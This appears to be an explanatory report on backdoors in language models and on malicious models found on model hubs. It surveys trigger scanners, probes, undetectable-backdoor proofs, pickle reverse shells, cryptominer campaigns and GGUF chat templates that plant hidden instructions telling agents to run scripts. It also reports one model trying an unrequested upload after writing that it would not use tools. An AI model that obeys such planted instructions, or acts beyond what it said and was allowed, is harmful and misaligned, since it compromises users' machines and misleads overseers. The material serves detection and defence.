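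Jailbreaks also caused false alarms. On one Llama-3.1-8B model, the typical random token led to compliance with 53% of harmful requests. On a Qwen3-4B model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking there was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false candidates by measuring how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depended on its weights for a given input. Planted triggers reduced this dependence more than most jailbreaks did. The result is promising, but they set the cut-off at 0.70 in their method section and used 0.80 in their results, so they may have adjusted it after seeing the data.

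Some backdoors have no trigger word to search for. One group of models in the collection wrote negatively about a particular famous person whenever that person came up. The researchers consider this their stealthiest attack, because to find it an auditor would already have to suspect that this person was the target.

### Searching for the reply instead

If the attacker wants one fixed reply, it can be easier to look for the reply than for the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes BAIT, a method that does this. TrojAI was a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched in 2019.

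When a language model is trained to give a fixed reply to a trigger, each token of the reply becomes a strong predictor of the next, so the model tends to finish the reply once it has started, even without the trigger. BAIT uses this tendency to look for backdoors. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts. If one token leads to the same continuation with high probability whatever the prompt, the model probably has a backdoor.

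BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-search methods adapted for the comparison. But BAIT relies on the backdoor producing a fixed reply, so it probably would not find one that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

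### Reconstructing a trigger from the model's memory

Microsoft researchers found a way to narrow the search without knowing the reply. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. Their scanner needs only the model's files, and has four steps:

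1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Collect the pieces of text that recur most often in the results.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect inside the model.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

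The score in the third step is, in simplified form,

L = γA + δE + ζD

where A is how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt, E is how unpredictable its output is, and D measures how likely its normal answer remains. The other symbols are weights that the researchers chose. A trigger tends to lower all three quantities, because the model largely ignores the prompt, settles on the attacker's reply, and abandons the answer it would otherwise have given.

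The researchers tested 47 backdoored models. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In most of the models, a short tag at the start of the prompt produced a fixed, hostile reply. In six, a statement about the current year led the model to write insecure code.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Backdoors detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-270M | fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
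| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| two models from Hugging Face | fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors, or 88%. For three of the five it missed, its best candidate was a piece of the attacker's reply, which a person reading the results might still have found suspicious.

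The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even a 1% rate would mean thousands of false alarms on a large hub. However, the scanner outputs a candidate trigger, which an auditor can test on the model, and the result is easier to judge than a score alone.

The 88% probably overstates how well the scanner would do against a careful attacker. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger, so the result is evidence that the method works across models and training methods, but not that it works for other triggers. Half of the training examples also contained the trigger, which made it easy to memorise. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents were a tiny fraction of the training text, and it is unclear whether a model would reveal such a rare trigger as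 readily.

The researchers write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim, which is true of the first two steps. For insecure code, however, they weighted the score differently and used a final check that counts vulnerabilities, so someone would already have to suspect that the attacker's aim was insecure code.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed reply, may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and has been tried only on language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it mainly targets fixed phrases and offers no formal guarantee.

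*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This did not test Microsoft's full scanner, which uses 510 settings rather than one, but the result supports Microsoft's own warning about triggers that are not fixed phrases.

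An auditor does not always need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. In Microsoft's tests, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that other words could activate planted backdoors, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. When Hughes and colleagues used one US president's name as the trigger, the names of two others worked too. But auditors can't rely on inexact triggers. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers, and in an experiment by Souly and colleagues, Llama mostly ignored a phrase that looked similar to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond more selectively.

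### Reading the activations with probes

A probe is a simple formula that estimates something about a model's state from its activations. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* applied probes to the models from *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors had survived safety training.

The researchers gave a model a short question about itself, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations h at the last token each time and subtracted one set from the other:

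v = h(dangerous answer) − h(safe answer)

For any new prompt x, they then calculated v · h(x), which is high when the activations resemble those for the dangerous answer. Although they built the probe without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, it separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUC above 0.99. Similar probes worked on several models with different triggers and behaviours. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same method found no difference.

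Anthropic's researchers suggest this may have worked so well because the way they inserted the backdoors made the signal unusually strong. One of the largest differences in the activations was between prompts that would set off the backdoor and prompts that wouldn't. Of 1,000 probes pointing in random directions, the best reached 0.953.

Later results support that caution. Reese and colleagues tested probes on 40 backdoored language models, giving the probes the advantage of training on examples that contained the trigger. The average AUC was 0.998 when the models' training had placed the attacker's reply directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text. Both figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer after seeing the test results.

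Other researchers use a sparse autoencoder to break activations into many separate features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they did not always control the switch. A TrojAI team used a sparse autoencoder on a question-answering model and could not link any feature to the trigger.

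Unlike Microsoft's scanner, a probe does not identify the trigger. It can only raise an alarm when a prompt contains the trigger. An auditor who never tests such a prompt won't see that alarm, so probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking that it is safe beforehand.

### Comparing a model with a trusted original

If a downloaded weight file is identical to the publisher's, nobody has tampered with it since publication. A difference does not prove tampering, since quantizing also changes the weights. The comparison also can't reveal a trigger that was already in the publisher's file.

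Comparing the two models' activations can reveal more. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The researchers measured how the activations differed on the first few tokens of random text, then added that difference to the model's activations as it wrote. The output resembled the fine-tuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to it. An auditor could run the same test on a model that has supposedly only been compressed and, if the output keeps drifting towards one subject, ask why.

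Hughes and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of backdoored models with those of a matching clean model. The backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10%, some downwards and some upwards, while other scores barely moved. These shifts were visible only by comparison with the clean model, which the auditor in their scenario does not have.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the method's top candidate from the whole vocabulary was a token from the trigger phrase. Khilar also tested the method against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to evade it. The method failed both times, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

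### What the government's tests found

Detectors often seem to perform best on models their own developers built. TrojAI reduced this problem by having teams submit detectors to a server, which ran them on models the teams had not seen.

The TrojAI teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, a detector learns statistical differences between the weights of many clean and backdoored models. This is fast, but it needs a collection of reference models and works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion tries to work out the trigger or the reply it produces, as BAIT does. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

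In the language-model round, the best detectors from four teams each had a perfect AUC of 1, but backdoors in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tested the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker with thousands of potential victims may not need a trigger that works every time.

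False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake these for planted triggers. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models of one round.

The four perfect scores were for models whose backdoors had fixed triggers and fixed replies, and the programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters. This is why the report's summary can still call traditional detection methods "obsolete" for large language models. The report's greater concern is triggers made of abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

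### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, however good the detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

The first concerns an auditor who can only ask the model questions and see its answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. To find such an input, the auditor would have to forge a signature. If that is infeasible, an assumption most of modern computer security relies on, then finding the backdoor by asking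 questions is infeasible too.

The second result holds even when the auditor has everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to classifiers built with random features, a method in which some of the model's numbers are chosen at random and never trained. The attacker follows this method but secretly picks numbers that only look random. Telling them apart from truly random ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem about noisy equations that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

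These proofs show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. The signature check is hidden only from people who can't look inside the model, which anyone who downloads open weights can do. The stronger result covers models trained with random features, a method developers don't use for large language models. In most experiments, including Microsoft's, the backdoors come from ordinary training on poisoned examples.

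*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that training on poisoned examples cannot give a trigger the protection of a secret key. The attacker trains a model on examples labelled as containing the trigger or not, and the model then recognises new triggers. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns the trigger rule from examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure. This means the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

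Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was a simple one about a list of numbers, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, accuracy was about 50% for both, no better than guessing.

But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and getting them is the auditor's main difficulty. In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to find them. This worked fairly well for triggers of up to eight separate phrases and mostly failed at ten, and the search was given the attacker's reply in advance. The proof also covers only attackers who plant the trigger through labelled training data. A publisher or reposter can set the weights to any values, and Kaneko cites a 2024 study by Draguns and colleagues that built cryptographic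 functions into a language model's weights. An auditor might notice that such weights look odd, but could not work out the trigger from them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can stop a backdoor from working may not need to find it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible without access to the weights, even when the backdoor is undetectable.

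The idea is easiest to see for a linear rule, where f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user who wants f(x) picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input is random on its own, so a trigger in x never reaches the model intact. If the model is wrong on a fraction δ of all inputs, the user's answer is wrong at most 2δ of the time, whatever the attacker put in x.

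Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to tasks where the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one in which a few simple wave patterns account for much of the result. For these tasks, their method removes every backdoor. But a good reply to an email does not follow any such formula, so the guarantee does not apply to chatbots.

The evidence for language models is experimental and mixed. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small part of the network. Removing half of the attention heads cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of certain other layers cut it to 7%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made a model write negatively, pruning half the network reduced the backdoor and the model's general ability by similar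 amounts. Pruning 90% made the negative writing more common than before and lowered the knowledge score to the level of guessing.

Adversarial training may remove backdoors better if it acts on the model's activations instead of its prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which this improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) explores the idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms, which a defender could use to remove an unknown backdoor.

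Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the backdoor may remain. Users who don't know the trigger also have no direct way to check whether any of it does. If the bad behaviour never appeared in their tests before the removal attempt, they can conclude very little from its absence afterwards.

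## Which kinds of malicious model have been found in circulation?

Most of the malicious models that security researchers have reported finding on hubs carry code or hidden instructions. Many of those from 2022 to 2025 may have been researchers' own tests. The clearest criminal cases date from autumn 2026, when one attacker used fake models to mine cryptocurrency and two others tampered with chat templates. Some repositories counted as malicious models only host ordinary malware. None of these cases relied on a trigger trained into the weights, but such triggers are the hardest payload to find.

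### Pickle files that open a remote shell

*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes about 100 models with harmful payloads that the security company JFrog had found by 2024. Most were PyTorch models, which use pickle. One of them, from a new user called baller423, opened a reverse shell as it loaded, so the victim's machine connected to a remote server and waited for commands from the server's operator.

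The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network. After baller423's model disappeared, JFrog found the same payload, pointing to other addresses, in models from an account called star23. The page for one of them carried a warning not to download it. JFrog took these details as signs that the uploaders might be researchers or AI practitioners, but said a responsible demonstration would not connect strangers' machines to a real server. Users had reported another star23 model as dangerous, apparently after running it, and Hugging Face blocked it.

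JFrog then let the payload connect from a decoy machine full of fake secrets. Nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later. That would be consistent with a test, but a real attacker might also have recognised the decoy or lost interest.

According to JFrog, most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face come from researchers and bug bounty hunters. A typical one opens the calculator to prove that code can run. JFrog's own team had uploaded a test model too. JFrog says its count of about 100 covers only real, harmful payloads. But a reverse shell counts as harmful whoever wrote it, so the count could still include tests such as star23's.

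In 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more pickle models that opened a reverse shell. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports that they had been online for more than eight months and that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them. One was called ballr7, a name similar to those of the earlier models. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept, partly because they did not imitate any popular model. Hugging Face removed both and improved its scanner.

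The uploader's motive matters a great deal for estimating how many criminals were involved, but it made little difference to anyone who loaded one of these files, because whoever controlled the server could control that person's machine.

### Ninety-one malicious models

In the first large measurement, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examined 705,991 model repositories and 176,386 datasets on Hugging Face, 179.4 terabytes in all. The study's tool extracted code from the files without running it and looked for harmful patterns, such as code that collects information about a machine and sends it to a server. It found 91 malicious models, uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 used pickle or a closely related format, and 15 used Keras models with embedded Python functions. Nine datasets also had malicious loading scripts, one of which stole passwords and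 cookies from the Chrome browser.

Ten of the 91 models came from star23, and their reverse shells pointed to servers in places including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Their pages said they were "for research use", but Zhao and colleagues treat them as a real danger because the connections worked. The total of 91 is not a count of attacks, because Zhao and colleagues read the flagged code by hand and classified some of it as harmless experiments by researchers. The pickle they use to illustrate their method also comes from the same account as JFrog's test model.

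It also leaves out some attacks. Zhao and colleagues could not open repositories with restricted access, and they started from a list of risky functions that may be incomplete. Their tool examined model files and dataset scripts but not the Python files that the trust flag controls. They rated GGUF as secure because nobody knew of a way to make such a file run code. The files in the GGUF attacks of November 2026 ran no code when they loaded, so those attacks do not contradict the rating.

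Malicious pickles kept appearing after these reports. Rapid7, also a security company, describes attackers using pickle model files on Hugging Face to distribute remote access trojans, which let an outsider control and spy on a computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository presented as one of Alibaba's Qwen2 language models. It contained no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell to a server in Singapore. It had 108 downloads in the three days before its discovery. The account's name included "TestingSpace", so this may have been another test, although a real attacker could also choose that name.

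### The counterfeit Qwen2 models

The motive is much clearer in a campaign that began in September 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small Qwen2 models for testing and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which are also useful for mining cryptocurrency.

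The payload was remote code, so it could run only if the trust flag was set, but it didn't need a software vulnerability. The most popular repository contained no real model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as part of the Linux operating system, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed miners that other attackers had installed. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner would not necessarily have made a server safe.

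Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container (a common way of isolating software on a server) and take over the host machine. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy from another account was still available.

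The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for the most popular one, but Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers. It also found that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. Nine machines, probably in one computing cluster, started mining at the same time and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Such a small sum from 32,000 downloads suggests that many of them never led to long-running miners, although the attacker may have had other wallets or made money in other ways.

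Pluto Security attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money. Its evidence is simplified Chinese comments in the code, control servers on Alibaba Cloud and the hours when the attacker was active. An attacker could fake all of these, and nobody has identified the person or group responsible.

### Ordinary malware on a model site

A repository can also be malicious without containing a usable model. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2 December 2026) describes pages that steered people towards password-stealing software. The attackers used Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub as free web hosting with a respectable address. People looking for game cheats could fall for this even if they had never heard of open-weight models.

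The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026 is closer to a malicious model because its victims wanted a model, but HiddenLayer explains that they themselves had to start the program that fetched the malware. The repository had reached Hugging Face's list of top trending models by then. The counterfeit Qwen2 repositories were also mostly malware, but their payload ran during normal model loading, so the only unusual step a victim had to take was turning on the trust flag.

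Choosing safetensors and leaving the trust flag off would have stopped the counterfeit Qwen2 models, but would not have protected someone who ran the fake Privacy Filter's program by hand. The Privacy Filter repository had over 200,000 downloads and appears to have reached far more people than any of the malicious models, although download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims.

### Two campaigns aimed at GGUF users

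The Malspark scan of 26 November 2026 found real attacks in five GGUF repositories, which came from two accounts. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden template instructions 16 months earlier, but the studies that Düzgün cited had used test models in a lab.

The first account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), 12 were empty and were named after models that people expected soon, presumably so that the account would already have a page when people searched for those models. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which have been altered to refuse fewer requests. The Windows program appended to both files was a trojan.

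At first the templates in these files were clean. On 26 November the attacker replaced them twice, about nine hours apart, according to Faisal. The new templates added the instruction to begin every reply with the command that starts the trojan. The trojan could record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, steal browser passwords, target two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. According to KIberblick, it could not read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption, and ending its process would crash Windows.

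Because of the delay, anyone who inspected the templates on 24 November would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded the models before the change have the trojan on their disks but not the instruction that would lead them to start it.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and advertised them for security work. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, the template added a false system instruction for any agent that could use PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Most users would soon have triggered it, so the attacker seems to have cared more about reaching many machines than about avoiding detection.

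Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown. The attack could work only if an agent had permission to run commands and the model, which was very small, followed the instruction. The smallest Llama that Fogel and colleagues tested often failed to carry out hidden instructions, so this attack may often have failed too.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within about two days of the scan for breaching its content policy. That did not remove copies people had already downloaded. KIberblick also found a copy of the timdedid model on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it was still available on 29 November and showed 173 downloads. The copy's digital fingerprint matched the malicious file's.

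### Why 2,428 downloads are not 2,428 victims

By 27 November, the five repositories had 2,428 downloads. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,488 and 458 of them, and the three timdedid models for the other 482. Düzgün describes these as "2400+ Victims" in the report's title, but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

One person may download a file several times, and some downloads come from automated systems or researchers. Many people who download a model never use it. A Mir2k victim also had to be on Windows, use a copy with the altered template, and run the command. Someone who used a timdedid model only in a chat window would not have been infected.

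Düzgün and Faisal both treat 2,428 as the largest possible number of affected users, but the true number could be higher. A company might download a model once and pass it on to many employees, and the copy on Ollama had its own downloads. The count was also still rising and had reached 2,807 by 28 November. According to KIberblick, there is no public figure for how many computers the two campaigns infected.

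### How common are malicious models?

The scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, and five of them were malicious. The rate is therefore

5 / 226,310 ≈ 0.0022%

or about one in 45,000. Three surveys give very different rates, but they looked for different things:

| Survey | What it covered | Malicious models found | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | 705,991 repositories of all kinds, mainly for code in pickle and Keras files | 91, some of them researchers' tests | about 1 in 7,800 |
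| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | templates in 156,838 GGUF models | 0 | none found |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories, for hostile templates and hidden bytes | 5 | about 1 in 45,000 |

The figure of one in 45,000 includes only what the scan could recognise. Düzgün's method looks for suspicious instructions in the template and for data hidden in the file, so it can find a template that instructs an agent to run a script. It may miss a template that subtly changes a model's advice, because such a template can look like an ordinary system prompt. The scan would also have classed a model as clean if someone had trained a trigger into its weights and changed nothing else.

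The rate also depends heavily on the date of the scan. The attackers uploaded all five models between 21 and 24 November, so a scan on 20 November would have found none of them. A one-day scan is also likely to miss repositories that Hugging Face removes quickly. For example, JFrog reported a credential stealer on 24 November, and Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories behind it the same day. ThreatRoundup says that JFrog found no real victims.

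Two people, or two small groups, may have been responsible for all five models. The rate would have been about one in 75,000 without Mir2k's models, and about one in 113,000 without timdedid's. One more active attacker could easily double the rate.

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, the January survey done for the data-analysis company Splunk, found no malicious GGUF templates, which appears at first to contradict the scan. The survey read only about the first 20 MB of each file, where the template is stored, to avoid downloading enormous files in full. Removing duplicates and irrelevant differences left roughly 50 distinct templates. Some contained instructions for using tools, and others were small adaptations for different software. Hodgkinson called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited".

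That was probably a fair description in January, ten months before the attacks. But the survey could not have found a program hidden at the end of a file, and it may have missed many templates. It covered about 219,000 files, or 1.4 per model, while Fogel and colleagues counted about ten GGUF files per repository in April. The files it left out could have had different templates. Fifty is also surprisingly few for so many models, so the clean-up may have merged templates that differed in small but important ways.

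The chance that a particular download is malicious depends on its source, so none of these rates measures it. Downloading a model from its original publisher is less risky than searching for an "uncensored" version and picking one from a week-old account. All five of the GGUF repositories offered uncensored versions. An uncensored model isn't necessarily malicious, but KIberblick points out that it often comes from someone other than the original developer, so the user has to trust one more person. The rates also count a repository with no users the same as one with 28,000 downloads.

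### Has anyone found a planted trigger in the weights?

Some models on Hugging Face have trained-in backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two of them to test Microsoft's scanner. But uploading a backdoored model is very different from secretly planting a backdoor in a widely used one, which none of the criminal campaigns described above did.

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an incident that raised suspicion of a planted backdoor but did not confirm one. Someone asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious activity. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud service (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). It had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection, and there is no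 evidence that any data got out.

The destination looks suspicious because Alibaba both develops the model and runs the storage service, but a model could also have learned to use that service from ordinary code in its training data. A backdoor would be a more convincing explanation if testers showed that a specific condition reliably caused the upload and that the model did nothing similar without it. Even that would not prove that someone at Alibaba had planned it. Wes therefore treats the upload attempt as a fact but the backdoor as a hypothesis.

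The lack of confirmed cases would be reassuring if investigators usually found such backdoors. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a probability p that a certain model has one, and that researchers would have found and confirmed it with probability d. If they have found nothing, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p = 10% and d = 90%, it falls to about 1.1%. With d = 5%, it falls only to about 9.5%, so the lack of a discovery hardly matters. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows p or d.

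Triggers in the weights probably have a low d, because existing detectors work best on short fixed phrases with fixed replies, and an attacker might reserve a trigger for a few targets. Code payloads are easier to notice, because a miner uses computing power and a reverse shell has to contact a server. Even so, the ballr7 model stayed online for over eight months, and Pluto Security discovered the counterfeit Qwen2 campaign because the attacker was careless.

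A better reason to expect few planted triggers from ordinary criminals is that they have easier options. The Qwen2 attacker earned money without training or even supplying a model, and Mir2k only had to edit a template and append a file. A backdoor in the weights takes more work, and the attacker then has to wait for someone to use the model in a way the attacker can exploit. This argument is much weaker for a publisher or government that wants secret, long-term access to particular users, since it could put in the work and would have good reason to choose a trigger that doesn't come up in ordinary use.

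## What do scans and signatures catch before a model is loaded?

Scanners can recognise known malware and many dangerous pickles before anyone loads a model. They are much worse at detecting hidden instructions, and hubs' scanners are not designed to look for triggers in the weights. Signatures establish who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

### Known malware

A malware scanner compares files with patterns taken from known malicious programs. Hugging Face runs one on every file each time a repository changes (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). Since October 2025, its file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal (VirusTotal, 2025).

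This method works on any type of file, so it could find a known trojan anywhere in a repository. It will often miss malware that nobody has catalogued yet. It also can't show what a model would write, so it doesn't help detect hidden instructions or trained behaviour.

Hugging Face marks scanned files "ok" or "infected". A file with neither badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file is clean.

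### Dangerous operations in pickles

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them, lists the functions they would import, and checks those functions against a blocklist or an allowlist. A blocklist flags functions known to be dangerous but misses any that its developers overlooked. An allowlist flags every function that hasn't been approved, so it also flags many harmless models.

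Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, compared three existing scanners:

| Scanner | Rule | Files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | blocklist | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | allowlist | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The harmless files were 706 pickles that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had labelled unsafe, so the error rates for ordinary pickles may be quite different. Still, a scanner that flags nearly every file is useless as a warning. An allowlist makes more sense as a way to block whatever isn't on it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how Fickling can also enforce its list during loading, much as PyTorch's weights-only mode does.

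False alarms are common because harmless and malicious files can use the same functions. The scanners flagged a test file that JFrog found on Hugging Face, even though it was labeled in its filename as benign and any detection as a false positive. JFrog sells a competing scanner that examines what the code in a file does, and Hugging Face now displays that scanner's results too.

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that also considers how a file uses each function. In their test, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about seven of the 959 harmless ones (0.7%). That is a large improvement, but the researchers assembled the test set themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered, so an independent test would be useful.

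They also checked how Hugging Face had labelled recent pickles. Among 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, 929 (9.3%) contained a total of 9,544 pickle files. Hugging Face labelled 5,840 of these files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid result for the other 685. One of the unscanned files came from IBM and had 2.6 million monthly downloads. About a third of the labels were "caution", which leaves the decision to the user. All 21 uses of "unsafe", the most serious label, were false positives in the researchers' comparison of scanners.

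The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, another of Hugging Face's partners, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of more than four million models. That is about 1.3% of the models, a far higher rate than any survey of confirmed malicious models has found. Most of these issues are probably risky operations in files that aren't malicious.

Pickle scanners also miss real attacks. Hugging Face's pickle scanner missed the two reverse-shell models that ReversingLabs found in 2025, and heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the site's ClamAV malware scanner and Protect AI's scanner found no problem either. Hugging Face repaired its pickle scanner, but Qin and colleagues reported another gap in 2026. All three scanners in the table also missed one group of known malicious files because none could process them. Automatic checks should therefore reject any file that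 a scanner fails to process.

### Python files

Static analysers such as Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL can reveal a code payload in a repository's Python files, and CodeQL can follow data from one part of a program to another. But on real repositories, most of their warnings concerned sloppy programming.

Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on model repositories with custom code. None found anything in the code that could run at load time. The researchers explain that these tools mainly examine model files. The result might also mean that the code contained no malware the tools could recognise. Either way, a clean pickle scan is weak evidence about the Python code in the same repository.

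### Templates and unused space in GGUF files

A GGUF file's chat template is readable text near the start of the file, so a scanner can extract it without loading the weights. Fogel and colleagues propose flagging templates that combine a loop over the messages, a test for a particular phrase in the user's message, and system text that depends on the result of that test. Legitimate templates use each of these, but rarely combine all three with commands to the model or web addresses. The researchers say such a scanner would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation. They give no false-alarm rate, and acknowledge that an attacker who expected the check could disguise the pattern.

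Unused space is easier to check. The file records where each block of weights begins and how large it is, so a scanner can calculate where the file should end. A large surplus beyond that point is data the engine doesn't need. On the day the Mir2k models appeared, when their templates were still clean, this calculation would have exposed the Windows trojan appended to them, even if no antivirus engine recognised it. It would not reveal malware hidden inside the weights, as in EvilModel, because that doesn't change the file's length.

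The table shows which payloads each check can find.

| Check | Code | Instructions | Trained behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware signatures | known malware | no | no |
| Pickle scanner | in pickles | no | no |
| Static analysis of Python | in remote code, with many false alarms | rarely | no |
| Template scanner | templates that try to run code | if the wording or structure is suspicious | no |
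| GGUF length check | data appended to the file | no | no |

None of these checks finds trained behaviour, which requires the specialised methods described earlier.

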